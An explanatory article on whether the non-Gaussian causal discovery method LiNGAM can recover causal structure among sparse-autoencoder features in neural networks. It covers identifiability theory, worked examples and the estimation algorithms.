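# Can non-Gaussian causal discovery (LiNGAM) recover causal structure among neural network features?

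## Causal graphs and the features inside a neural network

Causal discovery methods try to work out from data which variables influence which, usually because experiments would be too expensive or impossible. They take a table of measurements and return a graph with arrows. One of them, LiNGAM (the linear non-Gaussian acyclic model), dates from 2005–2006 and infers the direction of the arrows from the shape of the noise in the data. Researchers who study the insides of trained neural networks have a similar problem. They can split a network's internal state into thousands of "features", many of which respond to something a person can name, but a list of features doesn't show how they depend on one another. Whether it makes sense to apply causal discovery to these features depends on what an arrow between two of them would mean.

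### Arrows, equations and experiments

A causal graph is a set of variables joined by arrows from causes to effects. If no path of arrows leads back to where it started, the graph is a directed acyclic graph, or DAG. Each arrow represents a claim about what an experiment would show, and without these claims the graph would only summarise associations. According to Glymour, Zhang and Spirtes (2019), in *Review of Causal Discovery Methods Based on Graphical Models*, X → Y means that, with every other variable in the graph held fixed, X and Y vary together if someone forces X to vary, but not if someone forces Y to vary.

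Behind each variable stands a structural equation, a formula that gives the variable from its direct causes plus a disturbance. The disturbance (or noise) is whatever part of the variable the listed causes do not determine. For the chain X → Y → Z the equations might be

X = e₁
Y = 0.8X + e₂
Z = 0.5Y + e₃

with independent disturbances of variance 1, 0.36 and 0.75, which gives all three variables a variance of 1. An intervention swaps one equation for a constant. Setting X to 2, written do(X = 2), deletes the first line and leaves the others alone, so the average of Z moves from 0 to 0.5 × 0.8 × 2 = 0.8. Setting Z to 2 does nothing to X, since Z appears nowhere in the equation for X.

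Now turn the chain round, X ← Y ← Z:

Z = u₁
Y = 0.5Z + u₂
X = 0.8Y + u₃

with variances 1, 0.75 and 0.36. The correlations come out exactly as before: 0.8 between X and Y, 0.5 between Y and Z, 0.4 between X and Z. In both models X and Z are dependent, and in both they become independent once Y is known. Yet do(X = 2) now moves nothing at all. The two models disagree about every experiment on X and agree on every correlation, and someone who has only the correlations cannot choose between them. (LiNGAM gets its leverage from what non-Gaussian data contain beyond correlations.)

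The fork X ← Y → Z has the same pattern of independences as the chain X → Y → Z. Graphs that share all their conditional independences form a Markov equivalence class, and a method that tests only for independence can at best return the class, with some edges left undirected. Such a method can still identify two causes that meet in a common effect, X → Y ← Z. *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (Averin, Moysiadis and Katakis, 2026) explains that X and Z are independent at first and become dependent once Y is known, a pattern that no chain or fork can produce. But the search space is large, with more than three million possible acyclic graphs over six variables, according to *Computer-Aided Experiment Planning toward Causal Discovery in Neuroscience*.

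Even a perfect test of independence can give misleading results about causal structure, for two reasons. The first is a hidden common cause, an unmeasured variable that influences two or more measured ones and so makes them correlate without any arrow between them. The second is cancellation, where the effects along different paths add up to zero. If Y = 0.8X + e₂ as before, but Z = 0.5Y − 0.4X + e₃, then substituting gives Z = 0.5e₂ + e₃. Z no longer depends on X, although two causal paths lead from X to Z. Averin and colleagues use the general form of this example to explain the faithfulness assumption, which rules out such cancellations.

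### From activations to features

An activation is a number, or a vector of numbers, that a network computes at some layer for a given input. Most language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep one running vector per token, called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this vector as the sum of the token's original embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. Each layer reads from the stream through a linear map and adds its result back. Attention layers move information between tokens, while multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) work on each token separately.

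Elhage and colleagues also point out that rotating the whole stream, and adjusting the matrices that read from and write to it, would leave the network's behavior unchanged. So there is no reason to treat an individual coordinate of the stream as a natural variable. Interpretability researchers instead look for features, which are directions or units in activation space that respond to an identifiable property of the input, such as being in French.

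There may be more features than the stream has dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) gave this arrangement its name and showed it in small artificial networks. If n features have values f₁ to fₙ and directions w₁ to wₙ, the activation vector is

h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + fₙwₙ

and with n larger than the number of dimensions, m, the directions cannot all be at right angles. Reading along one of them then picks up a bit of the others. Superposition works anyway when features are rare. Suppose two non-negative features, nearly always zero, share a single dimension as h = f₁ − f₂. A positive h almost certainly means f₁ and a negative one f₂, and the reading fails only when both are on at once. According to Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a decoder that zeroes out negative values recovers nearly all the variance of both features in such a case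 as they get rarer, while the best linear decoder recovers half.

In a real network nobody knows the directions beforehand. Principal component analysis and ordinary independent component analysis (ICA, which splits mixed signals into independent non-Gaussian sources) return at most m of them, too few if there is superposition. Hence the sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a small network trained on recorded activations. It has an encoder and a decoder:

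z = σ(Uh + b)
ĥ = Dz + c

The encoder multiplies the activation vector h by a matrix U, adds a bias b and applies a function σ that sets most of the results to zero. The few nonzero entries of the resulting vector z are the active features. The decoder adds the matching columns of D and an offset c to get ĥ, an approximation of h. Training reduces the squared error between h and ĥ, while a penalty or a hard limit keeps z sparse.

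The person who trains the SAE chooses the length of z. Shi and colleagues mention a dictionary of 16 million entries for GPT-4 and one of 34 million for Claude 3 Sonnet, of which about 12 million ever fire. They warn against taking such figures as counts of the model's features, because entries overlap and one feature may split into several, but the literature still calls the entries features. A good reconstruction is also not evidence about causes. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) classifies SAE results as evidence of association only, because training finds a sparse way to rewrite the data and never involves changing a feature to see what follows.

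### Three graphs over the same features

"The causal structure among features" can refer to at least three graphs, and they need not agree.

**The computation graph.** A neural network is already a causal model whose equations are all known. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) treats the input text as the exogenous variables, the activations as the endogenous variables, and the layers as the structural equations. These equations have no disturbance term, which is a problem for LiNGAM. Arrows run from earlier layers to later ones. They never run from a later token to an earlier one, because the attention layers in this kind of model prevent each token from using information from later tokens.

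With this graph, one could say how later features or the output would have changed if a given feature had been off. The network's architecture fixes the direction of the arrows and nearly determines which arrows exist. Bleher (2026) remarks in *The Tangled Web They Weave* that interventions on single neurons reveal a link to every neuron downstream, and so just reproduce the wiring. The remaining task is to find the few links that matter on a given kind of input.

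In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) searched Pythia-70M, a small language model, for the feature circuits it uses to match a verb to its subject. Fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, whereas around 1,500 neurons accounted for only half. The comparison somewhat overstates the features' advantage, as Marks and colleagues acknowledge, because their nodes include the SAEs' reconstruction errors, each of which is a whole vector rather than one number.

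The directions of the arrows in the computation graph are already known, so LiNGAM's main benefit, recovering direction, isn't needed there. This makes the graph more useful for testing a method than as something to discover. If a method that uses only recorded values draws an arrow from layer 12 back to layer 5, that arrow is clearly wrong.

When one SAE computes two features from the same token at the same layer, both are functions of a single vector h, and neither appears in the other's equation. Setting one to zero leaves the other unchanged. Editing h along the first feature's direction and rerunning the encoder may change the second feature's value, but only because the encoder picks up overlapping directions. The correct causal graph for the forward pass therefore has no arrows between these features. Any dependence between them comes from earlier layers, and ultimately from the text,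 or from how the SAE divides the vector into features.

Mapping the dependence can still be worthwhile. *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2026) links features of one layer that tend to occur in the same passages, and presents the resulting graph as an answer to a question about the corpus. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) reduces each feature to on or off and fits a coupling for every pair, controlling for all the other features and for how often each one fires.

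These couplings have no direction, and they shouldn't be read as causal links whose direction is unknown. Glymour and colleagues note that a graph of this type, which joins two variables whenever they stay dependent given all the rest, also joins two unrelated causes of a common effect. In the collider X → Y ← Z above, it would have an edge between X and Z, where the causal graph has none. The same-layer graph shows which features go together in a body of text, and which of those associations the other features don't account for. A method that adds arrows to this graph needs an explanation of what they represent, since features in the same layer cannot influence one another.

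The **world graph** represents causal relations in the world that text describes, such as floods closing roads. A network trained on enough text may have features for floods and for road closures, and one could hope that statistics on the two would show which causes which. Those statistics might instead reflect what people write about floods and roads. The causal direction in the world can also be the opposite of the direction in the computation graph. In the sentence "The road closed because the river flooded", the closure comes first, so influence inside the network can pass from the tokens about the road to the tokens about the flood but not back, even though the flood caused the closure.

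McGrath and colleagues treat the network as a causal model, but explicitly do not claim that networks form causal models of their training data. Other researchers do look for such models. *LLMs Think with DAGs* (2026) tests whether a simple probe can read the dependency graph of a written reasoning problem from a model's hidden states. It also raises the harder question of whether the model uses that graph or merely contains enough information to reconstruct it. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) discusses an older case in which researchers found a neuron that tracked the sentiment of a review, and changed the sentiment of the generated text by fixing the neuron's value. This is good evidence that the network uses a variable that also exists in the world, but it doesn't show what caused the reviewer's sentiment.

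Causal representation learning studies when hidden causal variables can be identified from data, and it starts from assumptions about how those variables generate the data. Joshi and colleagues report that its guarantees typically require data from several interventions on the variables, and ordinary text isn't labelled with such interventions.

*Understanding Language Models 1* (Song, 2026) says that for the network's circuits the graph is given and the mechanisms need to be found, while for latent causes the variables themselves are unknown. Published feature graphs don't always make clear which of these they represent. For instance, *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning* (Meherab, Mohammad and Feroz, 2026) fits a DAG to SAE features and describes the edges as causal dependencies between concepts, which could describe the computation graph or the world graph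 about equally well.

### Activation patching and its price

For the computation graph there is a direct method, activation patching. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain it with two prompts, "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". Run the model on the Louvre prompt and save its activations. Run it on the Colosseum prompt, but overwrite one chosen activation with the saved value. Then see how far the output has moved from "Rome" towards "Paris", and repeat for every activation of interest. In symbols, the effect of an activation a on an output measure m is

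m(x | do(a = a′)) − m(x)

where x is the prompt and a′ the value from the other run. The activation can be a whole layer's output or one SAE feature. To test a single arrow rather than a total effect, path patching lets the change reach only one chosen component downstream.

Activation patching intervenes on the network, which provides evidence that correlations alone cannot, but its results need careful interpretation. Restoring one component does nothing if the behaviour also needs a second one that is still missing, and disabling one does nothing if another can produce the behaviour alone. McGrath and colleagues found that when they disabled one attention layer, a later one often increased its contribution and partly made up for the loss, so a patch can understate how much a component normally matters. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports that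 the choice of output measure and corrupted prompt can change the conclusions.

Patching every feature in a dictionary also takes a lot of computation. The *Gemma Scope 2 Technical Paper* (2025) describes SAEs for every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models, up to the 27-billion-parameter one. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) lists dictionaries of about 16,000 and 262,000 features in that collection, with targets of roughly 10 to 150 active features per token. Patching all the active features at one token is manageable, but patching each of 262,000 features in 100 contexts where it fires takes some 26 million runs of the model for one layer. Between two such layers, there are nearly 69 billion possible arrows to test one by one.

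Marks and colleagues use gradients to estimate the effect of every feature on one output measure from two forward passes and one backward pass. They found the estimates accurate except in the earliest parts of the network, where this simplest version gave values that were too low and they needed a version that takes more computation. Gradient estimates largely answer the objection that patching takes too much computation if the question concerns one behaviour. They help less with a full graph from features to features, because each later feature is a new output measure with its own gradient. Patching cannot recover the other two graphs, because the effect of one feature on another in the same layer is zero by construction, and things outside the network, such as a river, cannot be patched.

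Recording activations takes little compute by comparison. A single pass over a body of text gives the value of every feature at every token, and the same recording can be used for any pair of features. But as in the three-variable chain, the correlations fit the arrows in either direction. LiNGAM can determine the direction under certain conditions. Do the features inside a network meet those conditions well enough for LiNGAM to recover causal structure among them from observation alone? If it does return a graph, which of the three graphs is it?

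## Why non-Gaussian data can reveal the direction of cause

Correlations are not enough to determine the direction of the chain X → Y → Z, because the reversed chain produces the same correlations. LiNGAM can determine the direction if the process that generated the data meets strict assumptions. Most of the proof that these assumptions suffice depends on one fact about Gaussian distributions.

### The model

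Shimizu, Hoyer and colleagues (2006), in *A Linear Non-Gaussian Acyclic Model for Causal Discovery*, write every variable as a weighted sum of its direct causes plus a disturbance:

xᵢ = Σⱼ bᵢⱼxⱼ + eᵢ

The coefficient bᵢⱼ is the strength of the arrow from xⱼ to xᵢ, and it is zero if there is no such arrow. Once each variable has had its mean subtracted, all the equations fit into one line,

x = Bx + e

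where x is the list of variables, e the list of disturbances and B the matrix of coefficients. For the chain X → Y → Z with strengths 0.8 and 0.5, B has those two numbers in it and zeros everywhere else.

The formula already contains the assumption of linearity. Acyclicity means the variables can be ordered so that causes come before their effects. In such an order, which need not be known beforehand, all the nonzero entries of B lie below the diagonal.

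The remaining assumptions are that the disturbances are independent of one another and that each has some variance. Independence excludes hidden common causes. If an unmeasured variable influences both x₁ and x₂, its effects become part of both e₁ and e₂, making them dependent. Variance is needed because if y were always exactly 2x, then x = y/2 would describe the data just as well, and we could not tell from the data which variable caused the other.

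Finally, the disturbances must be non-Gaussian. Shimizu and colleagues assume that all of them are, but the proof still holds if one is Gaussian, as *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (2026) points out.

Unlike methods that rely on conditional independences, LiNGAM does not have to assume faithfulness.

### A tie between two Gaussian variables

The smallest case has two variables, both with mean 0 and variance 1, where x causes y:

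y = ρx + e

Here ρ is also the correlation between x and y, and e has variance 1 − ρ². Fitting the model in the wrong direction gives x = ρy + r, where r is the residual. Since x and y both have variance 1, least squares gives the same slope and the same residual variance in both directions.

Suppose x and e are Gaussian. The residual r has no correlation with y, because least squares always removes it, and for jointly Gaussian variables zero correlation implies independence. So r is independent of y, just as e is independent of x, and the reversed equation satisfies every requirement for a structural equation. The joint density of x and y is proportional to

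exp( −(x² − 2ρxy + y²) / 2(1 − ρ²) )

which stays the same when x and y trade places. A million observations would still give both directions exactly the same likelihood. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, call the situation "completely symmetric".

The two directions fit equally well even without equal variances. *Causal Discovery with Continuous Additive Noise Models* (2013) gives the reverse slope for any Gaussian pair. If Y = 2X + N, and X and N both have variance 1, that slope is 0.4. The noise makes it smaller than the 0.5 you would get by ignoring N and solving the equation for X. The residual X − 0.4Y is again independent of Y, so the reversed model is also valid.

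### The residual in the wrong direction

Now keep e Gaussian, set ρ = 0.5, and make x non-Gaussian. Let x be 0 eight times out of nine, and otherwise 3 or −3 with equal probability. Its mean is still 0 and its variance still 1, so every correlation is the same as in the Gaussian case. (Shimizu and colleagues ask for continuous disturbances, but the argument that follows doesn't need them to be.)

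Substituting y = 0.5x + e into the wrong-way residual gives

r = x − 0.5y = 0.75x − 0.5e

and, since e has variance 0.75, its covariance with y is 0.75 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.75 = 0. So far this looks like the Gaussian case. But consider the observations where y is close to 0. In about 97% of them x is 0, and so r is close to 0 as well. Where y is close to 3, x is 3 in about 85% of cases and 0 in nearly all the others, which puts r near 1.5 or near −1.5 and almost never near 0. Anyone who knows y therefore knows a good deal about the size of r. In the correct direction nothing like this happens, as e has the same distribution whatever x is.

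*Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) stresses that correlation tests can't implement LiNGAM, because the residual is uncorrelated with the predictor in both directions but independent of it in only one.

One might suspect that the example works only because x is such an odd variable. It doesn't, and the reason is a theorem that Georges Darmois and V. P. Skitovich proved independently in 1953. Take independent variables u₁ to uₙ and form two weighted sums of them:

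v₁ = a₁u₁ + … + aₙuₙ
v₂ = b₁u₁ + … + bₙuₙ

If v₁ and v₂ are independent, then every uᵢ that has a nonzero weight in both sums is Gaussian (or constant, which the model excludes). In the example, v₁ is r and v₂ is y, and both are sums of x and e with nonzero weights. If r and y were independent, x and e would both be Gaussian. Since x isn't, r and y are dependent.

For two variables with finite variance the proof is short. The characteristic function of a variable v is the average of exp(isv), as a function of s, and it determines the distribution of v completely. Write Ψₓ and Ψₑ for the logarithms of the characteristic functions of x and e. Because x and e are independent, the logarithm of the joint characteristic function of r and y is

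Ψₓ(0.75s + 0.5t) + Ψₑ(−0.5s + t)

If r and y were independent too, this would have to equal a function of s alone plus a function of t alone. Differentiating such a sum once in s and once in t gives zero, so

0.375 Ψₓ″(0.75s + 0.5t) = 0.5 Ψₑ″(−0.5s + t)

We can choose s and t so that the argument on the left changes while the argument on the right stays fixed. The right side then doesn't change, so the left side can't either, and Ψₓ″ must be constant. The same reasoning shows that Ψₑ″ is constant. Ψₓ and Ψₑ are therefore quadratic, which is true of non-constant variables only if they are Gaussian. At s = t = 0 the equation reduces to the condition that r and y have zero covariance, so all the extra information comes from the other values of s and t.

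*On the Darmois-Skitovich Theorem and Spatial Independence in Blind Source Separation* (Pavan and Miranda, 2018) outlines the general proof, which works for any number of variables and doesn't need derivatives. A lemma first shows that the logarithms must be polynomials. An older theorem then rules out all polynomials except those that correspond to constants or Gaussian variables.

*Causal Discovery with Continuous Additive Noise Models* states as a proposition that a linear model of two variables is reversible if and only if the cause and the noise are both Gaussian. If either is even slightly non-Gaussian, the causal direction can be identified in principle, though how many observations this would take is a separate question.

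### Measuring the asymmetry with cumulants

Cumulants give the dependence a size. They are a family of numbers that describe a distribution, beginning with the mean and the variance. The joint cumulant of two variables is their covariance. For four variables with mean 0 it is

cum(a,b,c,d) = E[abcd] − E[ab]E[cd] − E[ac]E[bd] − E[ad]E[bc]

that is, the average of the product minus what the covariances alone would lead one to expect. The same variable may fill several of the four places. With x in all of them, and variance 1, the formula reduces to E[x⁴] − 3, which is the excess kurtosis: 0 for a Gaussian, and positive for a variable with rare large values. The three-valued x above has E[x⁴] = 81/9 = 9 and so an excess kurtosis of 6.

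Two rules are enough for the calculation. A cumulant is linear in each place, so cum(x,x,x,ρx + e) = ρ cum(x,x,x,x) + cum(x,x,x,e). And it is zero whenever the variables in it include two that are independent, if those two are the only ones involved, which removes every term that mixes x with e. Write κ for the excess kurtosis of x. Then

cum(x,x,x,y) = ρκ = 0.5 × 6 = 3
cum(x,y,y,y) = ρ³κ = 0.125 × 6 = 0.75

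The weight ρ enters the first cumulant once, because y appears in it once, and enters the second, cum(x,y,y,y), three times. If y were the cause, the pattern would be reversed, and cum(x,y,y,y) would be larger in absolute value. Someone who knows nothing about the process can estimate both cumulants from the data and compare them.

Hyvärinen and Smith (2013), in *Pairwise Likelihood Ratios for Estimation of Non-Gaussian Structural Equation Models*, turn this into a rule. They compute

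ρ [cum(x,x,x,y) − cum(x,y,y,y)]

and prove that it equals κ(ρ² − ρ⁴) if x causes y, and minus the same expression, with the kurtosis of y in place of κ, if y causes x. As ρ² is always larger than ρ⁴, the sign gives the direction, so long as the kurtosis of the cause is positive. (If it is negative, the sign flips.) In the example the result is 1.125, so the arrow runs from x to y.

They also explain the rule through regression towards the mean. When x has rare large values, x and y are both large mostly when a large x has caused a large y. At those moments x tends to be further from zero than y, because |ρ| is less than 1. The average of x³y is therefore larger than the average of xy³.

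The rule requires no assumption about the shape of e. This is an advantage over a simpler heuristic, which takes the more non-Gaussian variable to be the cause because adding noise makes things more Gaussian. If e had an excess kurtosis of 20, the excess kurtosis of y would be about 11.6, nearly twice that of x, and the heuristic would wrongly pick y as the cause. The two cross-cumulants would still be 3 and 0.75.

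The wrong-way residual shows the same asymmetry from the other side. It has zero covariance with y, yet by the two rules

cum(r,y,y,y) = 0.75 × 0.5³ × 6 = 0.5625

where independence would require 0. Gaussian e adds nothing, since all its cumulants beyond the variance are zero. This particular number isn't a complete test of independence, though. If e had an excess kurtosis of 2, the contribution from e would cancel the contribution from x exactly, and cum(r,y,y,y) would be 0. The residual would still depend on y, as the Darmois–Skitovich theorem guarantees, and another cumulant would reveal it: cum(r,r,y,y) would be 1.125.

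The direction rule has a similar gap, because a non-Gaussian cause can have zero excess kurtosis, and then the rule returns 0 whichever variable is the cause. Hyvärinen and Smith also warn that cumulants are very sensitive to outliers, and for real data they prefer a version that replaces the cube with a function that grows more slowly.

The expression κ(ρ² − ρ⁴) also shows when the direction is hard to detect. It is proportional to κ, so it is small when the cause is nearly Gaussian. For a given κ, it is largest at ρ of about 0.71, where it equals κ/4. At ρ = 0.1 it is only about κ/100, because x and y are then only weakly related. At ρ = 0.99 it is about κ/50, because y is then almost a copy of x and the two directions make nearly the same predictions.

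Hyvärinen and Smith relate this to likelihood. If the true distributions were known, the average log-likelihood of "x causes y" minus that of "y causes x" would approach, as the sample grows, the mutual information between y and r minus the mutual information between x and e. Mutual information measures dependence of any kind and is zero only for independent variables. If x is the cause, the second term is zero, so the average evidence per observation for the correct direction approaches the mutual information between y and the wrong-way residual r. For Gaussian data, this is also zero, and the likelihood does not favor either direction.

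### From a pair to a whole graph

Comparing variables two at a time isn't enough for a larger graph, because a third measured variable may influence both members of a pair. Neither direction then gives an independent residual. Shimizu and colleagues deal with all the variables at once. They solve x = Bx + e for x:

x = (I − B)⁻¹e = Ae

where I is the identity matrix. Each observed variable is now a weighted sum of the disturbances, and the entry of A in row i and column j is the total effect of xⱼ on xᵢ, added up over all the paths between them.

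This is the model behind ICA, with the disturbances as the independent sources and A as the unknown mixing matrix. Comon's *Independent Component Analysis, a new concept?* (1994) shows that if A is invertible and at most one source is Gaussian, the distribution of x determines A except for the order and scale of its columns.

The Darmois–Skitovich theorem also implies that the sources are unique up to order, sign and scale if at most one is Gaussian. Suppose two sets of independent sources, s and s′, explain the same data. Then s′ = Ms for some matrix M, and if all sources have variance 1, M must be orthogonal (a rotation or reflection). If M does more than reorder the sources and change their signs, at least two of its columns have two or more nonzero entries, because an orthogonal matrix can't have just one such column. Each of these columns corresponds to a source in s that contributes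 to two different members of s′. Those two members are independent, so by the theorem the source they share is Gaussian. There would then be at least two Gaussian sources, which the assumption rules out. With two or more Gaussian sources, the data can't fully determine the sources, since Hyvärinen and colleagues show that rotating independent Gaussians with equal variance leaves their joint distribution unchanged.

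For most uses of ICA the order and scale of the sources are unimportant. For LiNGAM they are essential, because until each disturbance has been matched to its own variable there is no way to read off B. The matching is possible because the graph has no cycles. It is easiest to see with the inverse of A,

W = A⁻¹ = I − B

which has one row per disturbance and one column per variable. Its diagonal entries are all 1, since no variable is its own cause. ICA returns the rows of W in an arbitrary order, each multiplied by an arbitrary number.

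Take the earlier model in which two effects cancel, X = e₁, Y = 0.8X + e₂ and Z = 0.5Y − 0.4X + e₃, with at most one Gaussian disturbance. ICA might return these rows:

| Row | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| first | 4 | −5 | 10 |
| second | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| third | 1.6 | −2 | 0 |

Each row must belong to a variable whose entry in that row isn't zero. The second row can only belong to X. The third could belong to X or Y, but X is taken, so it belongs to Y, which leaves Z for the first row. The same elimination works for any acyclic graph. A variable without causes has a row with a single nonzero entry. Each later variable in causal order has nonzero entries only for itself and for variables that already have rows, so there is only one choice at each step. Shimizu and colleagues prove in general that only one ordering of the rows leaves no zeros on the diagonal.

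Dividing each row by its diagonal entry then fixes the scale, giving (1, 0, 0) for X, (−0.8, 1, 0) for Y and (0.4, −0.5, 1) for Z. Subtracting this matrix from the identity matrix recovers the coefficients 0.8, −0.4 and 0.5, and therefore every arrow.

Since X and Z are independent in this model, a method that looks for independences would find no influence of X on Z. ICA finds the arrow from X to Z because the entry for X in Z's row of W is the direct effect, which is nonzero even though the total effect in A is zero. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* notes that LiNGAM can tell the chain X → Y → Z from the fork X ← Y → Z in the same way.

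If the graph may contain cycles, the matching can fail. Let x₁ = 0.5x₂ + e₁ and x₂ = 0.5x₁ + e₂. The rows of W are (1, −0.5) and (−0.5, 1), and neither contains a zero. Swapping them and rescaling gives a second model, with both coefficients equal to 2, that fits the data equally well. Shimizu and colleagues give the general form of this example. In a graph without cycles, one of the two coefficients would be zero, so the swap would require dividing by zero.

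*DirectLiNGAM* (Shimizu, Inazumi and colleagues, 2011) gives another proof, which avoids ICA. It shows that a variable has no causes among the others if and only if it is independent of every residual left when each of the others is regressed on it. One direction of the proof is simple, and the other again uses the Darmois–Skitovich theorem. Removing that variable's influence from the rest leaves a smaller LiNGAM model with the same causal order, so the argument can be repeated on the remaining variables. Both proofs have led to practical estimation algorithms.

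### What the theorem guarantees

If the assumptions hold, the distribution of the observed variables determines the whole graph, including the direction of every edge, and all the coefficients. Finding them requires no experiment or prior knowledge of the causal order. The coefficients also give the result of any intervention on these variables. In the cancelling model, for instance, raising X by 1 doesn't change the average of Z, but raising X by 1 while holding Y fixed lowers that average by 0.4.

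But this is a statement about the distribution, which an analyst would know exactly only with infinite data. Hyvärinen and colleagues define a model as identifiable when different parameter settings always produce different distributions, and they emphasise that identifiability is a property of the model, not of any estimation method. An algorithm run on a finite sample may still get arrows wrong.

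The theorem also guarantees nothing if its assumptions are false, and small departures can matter. *Causal discovery under mean independence and linearity* (2026) studies disturbances that don't help predict one another's averages but may be dependent in other ways, such as by tending to be large at the same time. Methods that assume full independence can then fail even with unlimited data. The causal direction may still be identifiable, but under different conditions.

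Shimizu and colleagues tried their method on 22 real time series, using the order in time as the correct causal order. The method found the correct order in 5 series and the reverse order in 9. It found no connections in one and gave no consistent answer in the other 7. The reversed cases included the daily price of IBM shares. For one of the inconsistent series, carbon dioxide above Mauna Loa, the researchers suggest that the process may be nonlinear or have outside causes. These were small tests of an early implementation, but they are evidence that LiNGAM's assumptions matter in practice.

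Some violations are detectable. If the estimated disturbances are dependent, or the estimated B is far from any acyclic pattern, the model is wrong. Passing these checks doesn't prove it right, and Shimizu and colleagues say that only controlled experiments can verify a causal model. They expect trouble mainly in artificially constructed cases, which seems too optimistic. Suppose an unmeasured variable h sets x = h exactly and y = 0.5h + e. Then x and y have exactly the same joint distribution as in the worked example. Every check succeeds and LiNGAM draws an arrow from x to y, even though setting x by hand would not change y. Two features in the same layer of a network could be related this way if one copies a quantity from an earlier layer and the other mixes that quantity with something else.

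## How LiNGAM is estimated and how much data it needs

Two algorithms estimate a LiNGAM graph from a finite set of observations. ICA-LiNGAM follows the proof that uses independent component analysis, and DirectLiNGAM follows the proof based on finding a variable without causes.

### ICA-LiNGAM

*Discovery of non-gaussian linear causal models using ICA* (Shimizu, Hyvärinen and colleagues, 2005) describes the algorithm. It begins by running ICA on the centred data to estimate W, the matrix that turns the variables back into disturbances. ICA programs usually whiten the data first, which makes the variables uncorrelated and gives each a variance of 1. After that, only a rotation is unknown, and the program adjusts it step by step until the outputs look as non-Gaussian as possible.

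Take the earlier model in which two effects cancel, with Y = 0.8X + e₂ and Z = 0.5Y − 0.4X + e₃. With exact data, some entries of W are zero. With a finite sample ICA might instead return:

| Row | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| first | 4.1 | −4.9 | 9.8 |
| second | 2.9 | 0.1 | −0.05 |
| third | 1.5 | −2.1 | 0.08 |

None of the entries is exactly zero, so the rule "no zeros on the diagonal" no longer picks out one order of the rows. The second step therefore chooses the order that minimises

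Σᵢ 1/|Wᵢᵢ|

which heavily penalises small diagonal entries. Giving the second row to X, the third to Y and the first to Z costs about 0.9. The next best of the six orders costs about 10.8. With fewer than about eight variables a program can try every order, and for more there are fast exact algorithms, since this is a standard assignment problem.

The third and fourth steps rescale the rows and read off the coefficients, as in the proof. In the example, this gives 0.71 for the arrow from X to Y, −0.42 for X to Z and 0.5 for Y to Z. It also gives three spurious coefficients, all below 0.04, for the reverse arrows.

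The fifth step looks for a causal order, an order of the variables that puts the large coefficients below the diagonal. For larger graphs, where a program can't try every order, the algorithm sets the p(p + 1)/2 smallest entries (where p is the number of variables) to zero, because the coefficient matrix of an acyclic graph has at least that many zeros. If the remaining arrows still form a cycle, it sets the next smallest entry to zero and checks again.

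Finally, pruning removes weak arrows. Shimizu and colleagues keep the causal order fixed, re-estimate the coefficients on resampled data, and drop those whose mean is small compared with their standard deviation. Later implementations often use the adaptive lasso, a regression whose penalty sets weak coefficients to exactly zero.

The first step is the weak point because the search for the rotation needs a starting guess. A bad guess may lead it to a local optimum, where no small change helps even though a better solution exists elsewhere. The second and fifth steps also depend on the variables' units, so rescaling a variable can change the estimated order when the sample is small.

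### DirectLiNGAM

DirectLiNGAM avoids the search by finding the causal order one variable at a time. It regresses every variable on each of the others separately and measures the dependence between each predictor and the residuals. The variable with the smallest total dependence as a predictor goes first in the order. The algorithm then replaces the other variables with their residuals from regression on that variable and repeats the process to find the next one.

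In the same example, regressing Y on X leaves e₂. X and Z are uncorrelated, so regressing Z on X leaves Z itself, which equals 0.5e₂ + e₃. Both residuals are independent of X. When Y or Z is the regressor instead, at least one residual depends on it, so X comes first. Regressing Z's residual on Y's leaves e₃, which is independent of e₂, so Y comes second. Ordinary regressions on the original data, in the order X, Y, Z, then give the coefficients.

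Correlation cannot measure dependence here. Shimizu and colleagues used a kernel-based estimate of mutual information in the DirectLiNGAM paper, which compares all the observations with one another. Many later versions use Hyvärinen and Smith's likelihood ratio, which takes less computation.

The algorithm needs no starting guess and finishes in as many rounds as there are variables. It is guaranteed to find the correct answer only if the sample is infinite and the data follow the model exactly. With finite data, it can pick the wrong variable in an early round, and it then subtracts the wrong effects in every later round.

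Shimizu and colleagues compared the two algorithms on simulated sparse graphs. Each entry below is the median error across five datasets, where the error is the square root of the summed squared errors in all coefficients.

| Variables | Observations | Error, ICA-LiNGAM | Error, DirectLiNGAM | CPU time, ICA-LiNGAM | CPU time, DirectLiNGAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 500 | 3.01 | 0.48 | 0.7 s | 15 s |
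| 10 | 2,000 | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.3 s | 67 s |
| 100 | 500 | 40.77 | 5.75 | 46 s | 2.4 h |
| 100 | 2,000 | 36.52 | 2.35 | 70 s | 19.9 h |

With 100 variables, four times as much data hardly helped ICA-LiNGAM, which suggests that its errors came mainly from a failing search rather than sampling noise. DirectLiNGAM was far more accurate but took up to a thousand times as long. For n observations of p variables, the estimated amount of computation grows like np³ + p⁴ for ICA-LiNGAM and like np³M² + p⁴M³ for DirectLiNGAM with the kernel measure, where M is the size of an approximation to the kernel matrices.

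ICA-LiNGAM sometimes does better than DirectLiNGAM, though. Harada and Fujisawa (2020), in *Estimation of Structural Causal Model via Sparsely Mixing Independent Component Analysis*, treated each day's 24 hourly pollution readings in Beijing as 24 variables. If each hour depends mainly on the hour before, the correct graph is a chain. At one station, ICA-LiNGAM recovered the chain with some extra arrows, while DirectLiNGAM missed about half of the chain or more.

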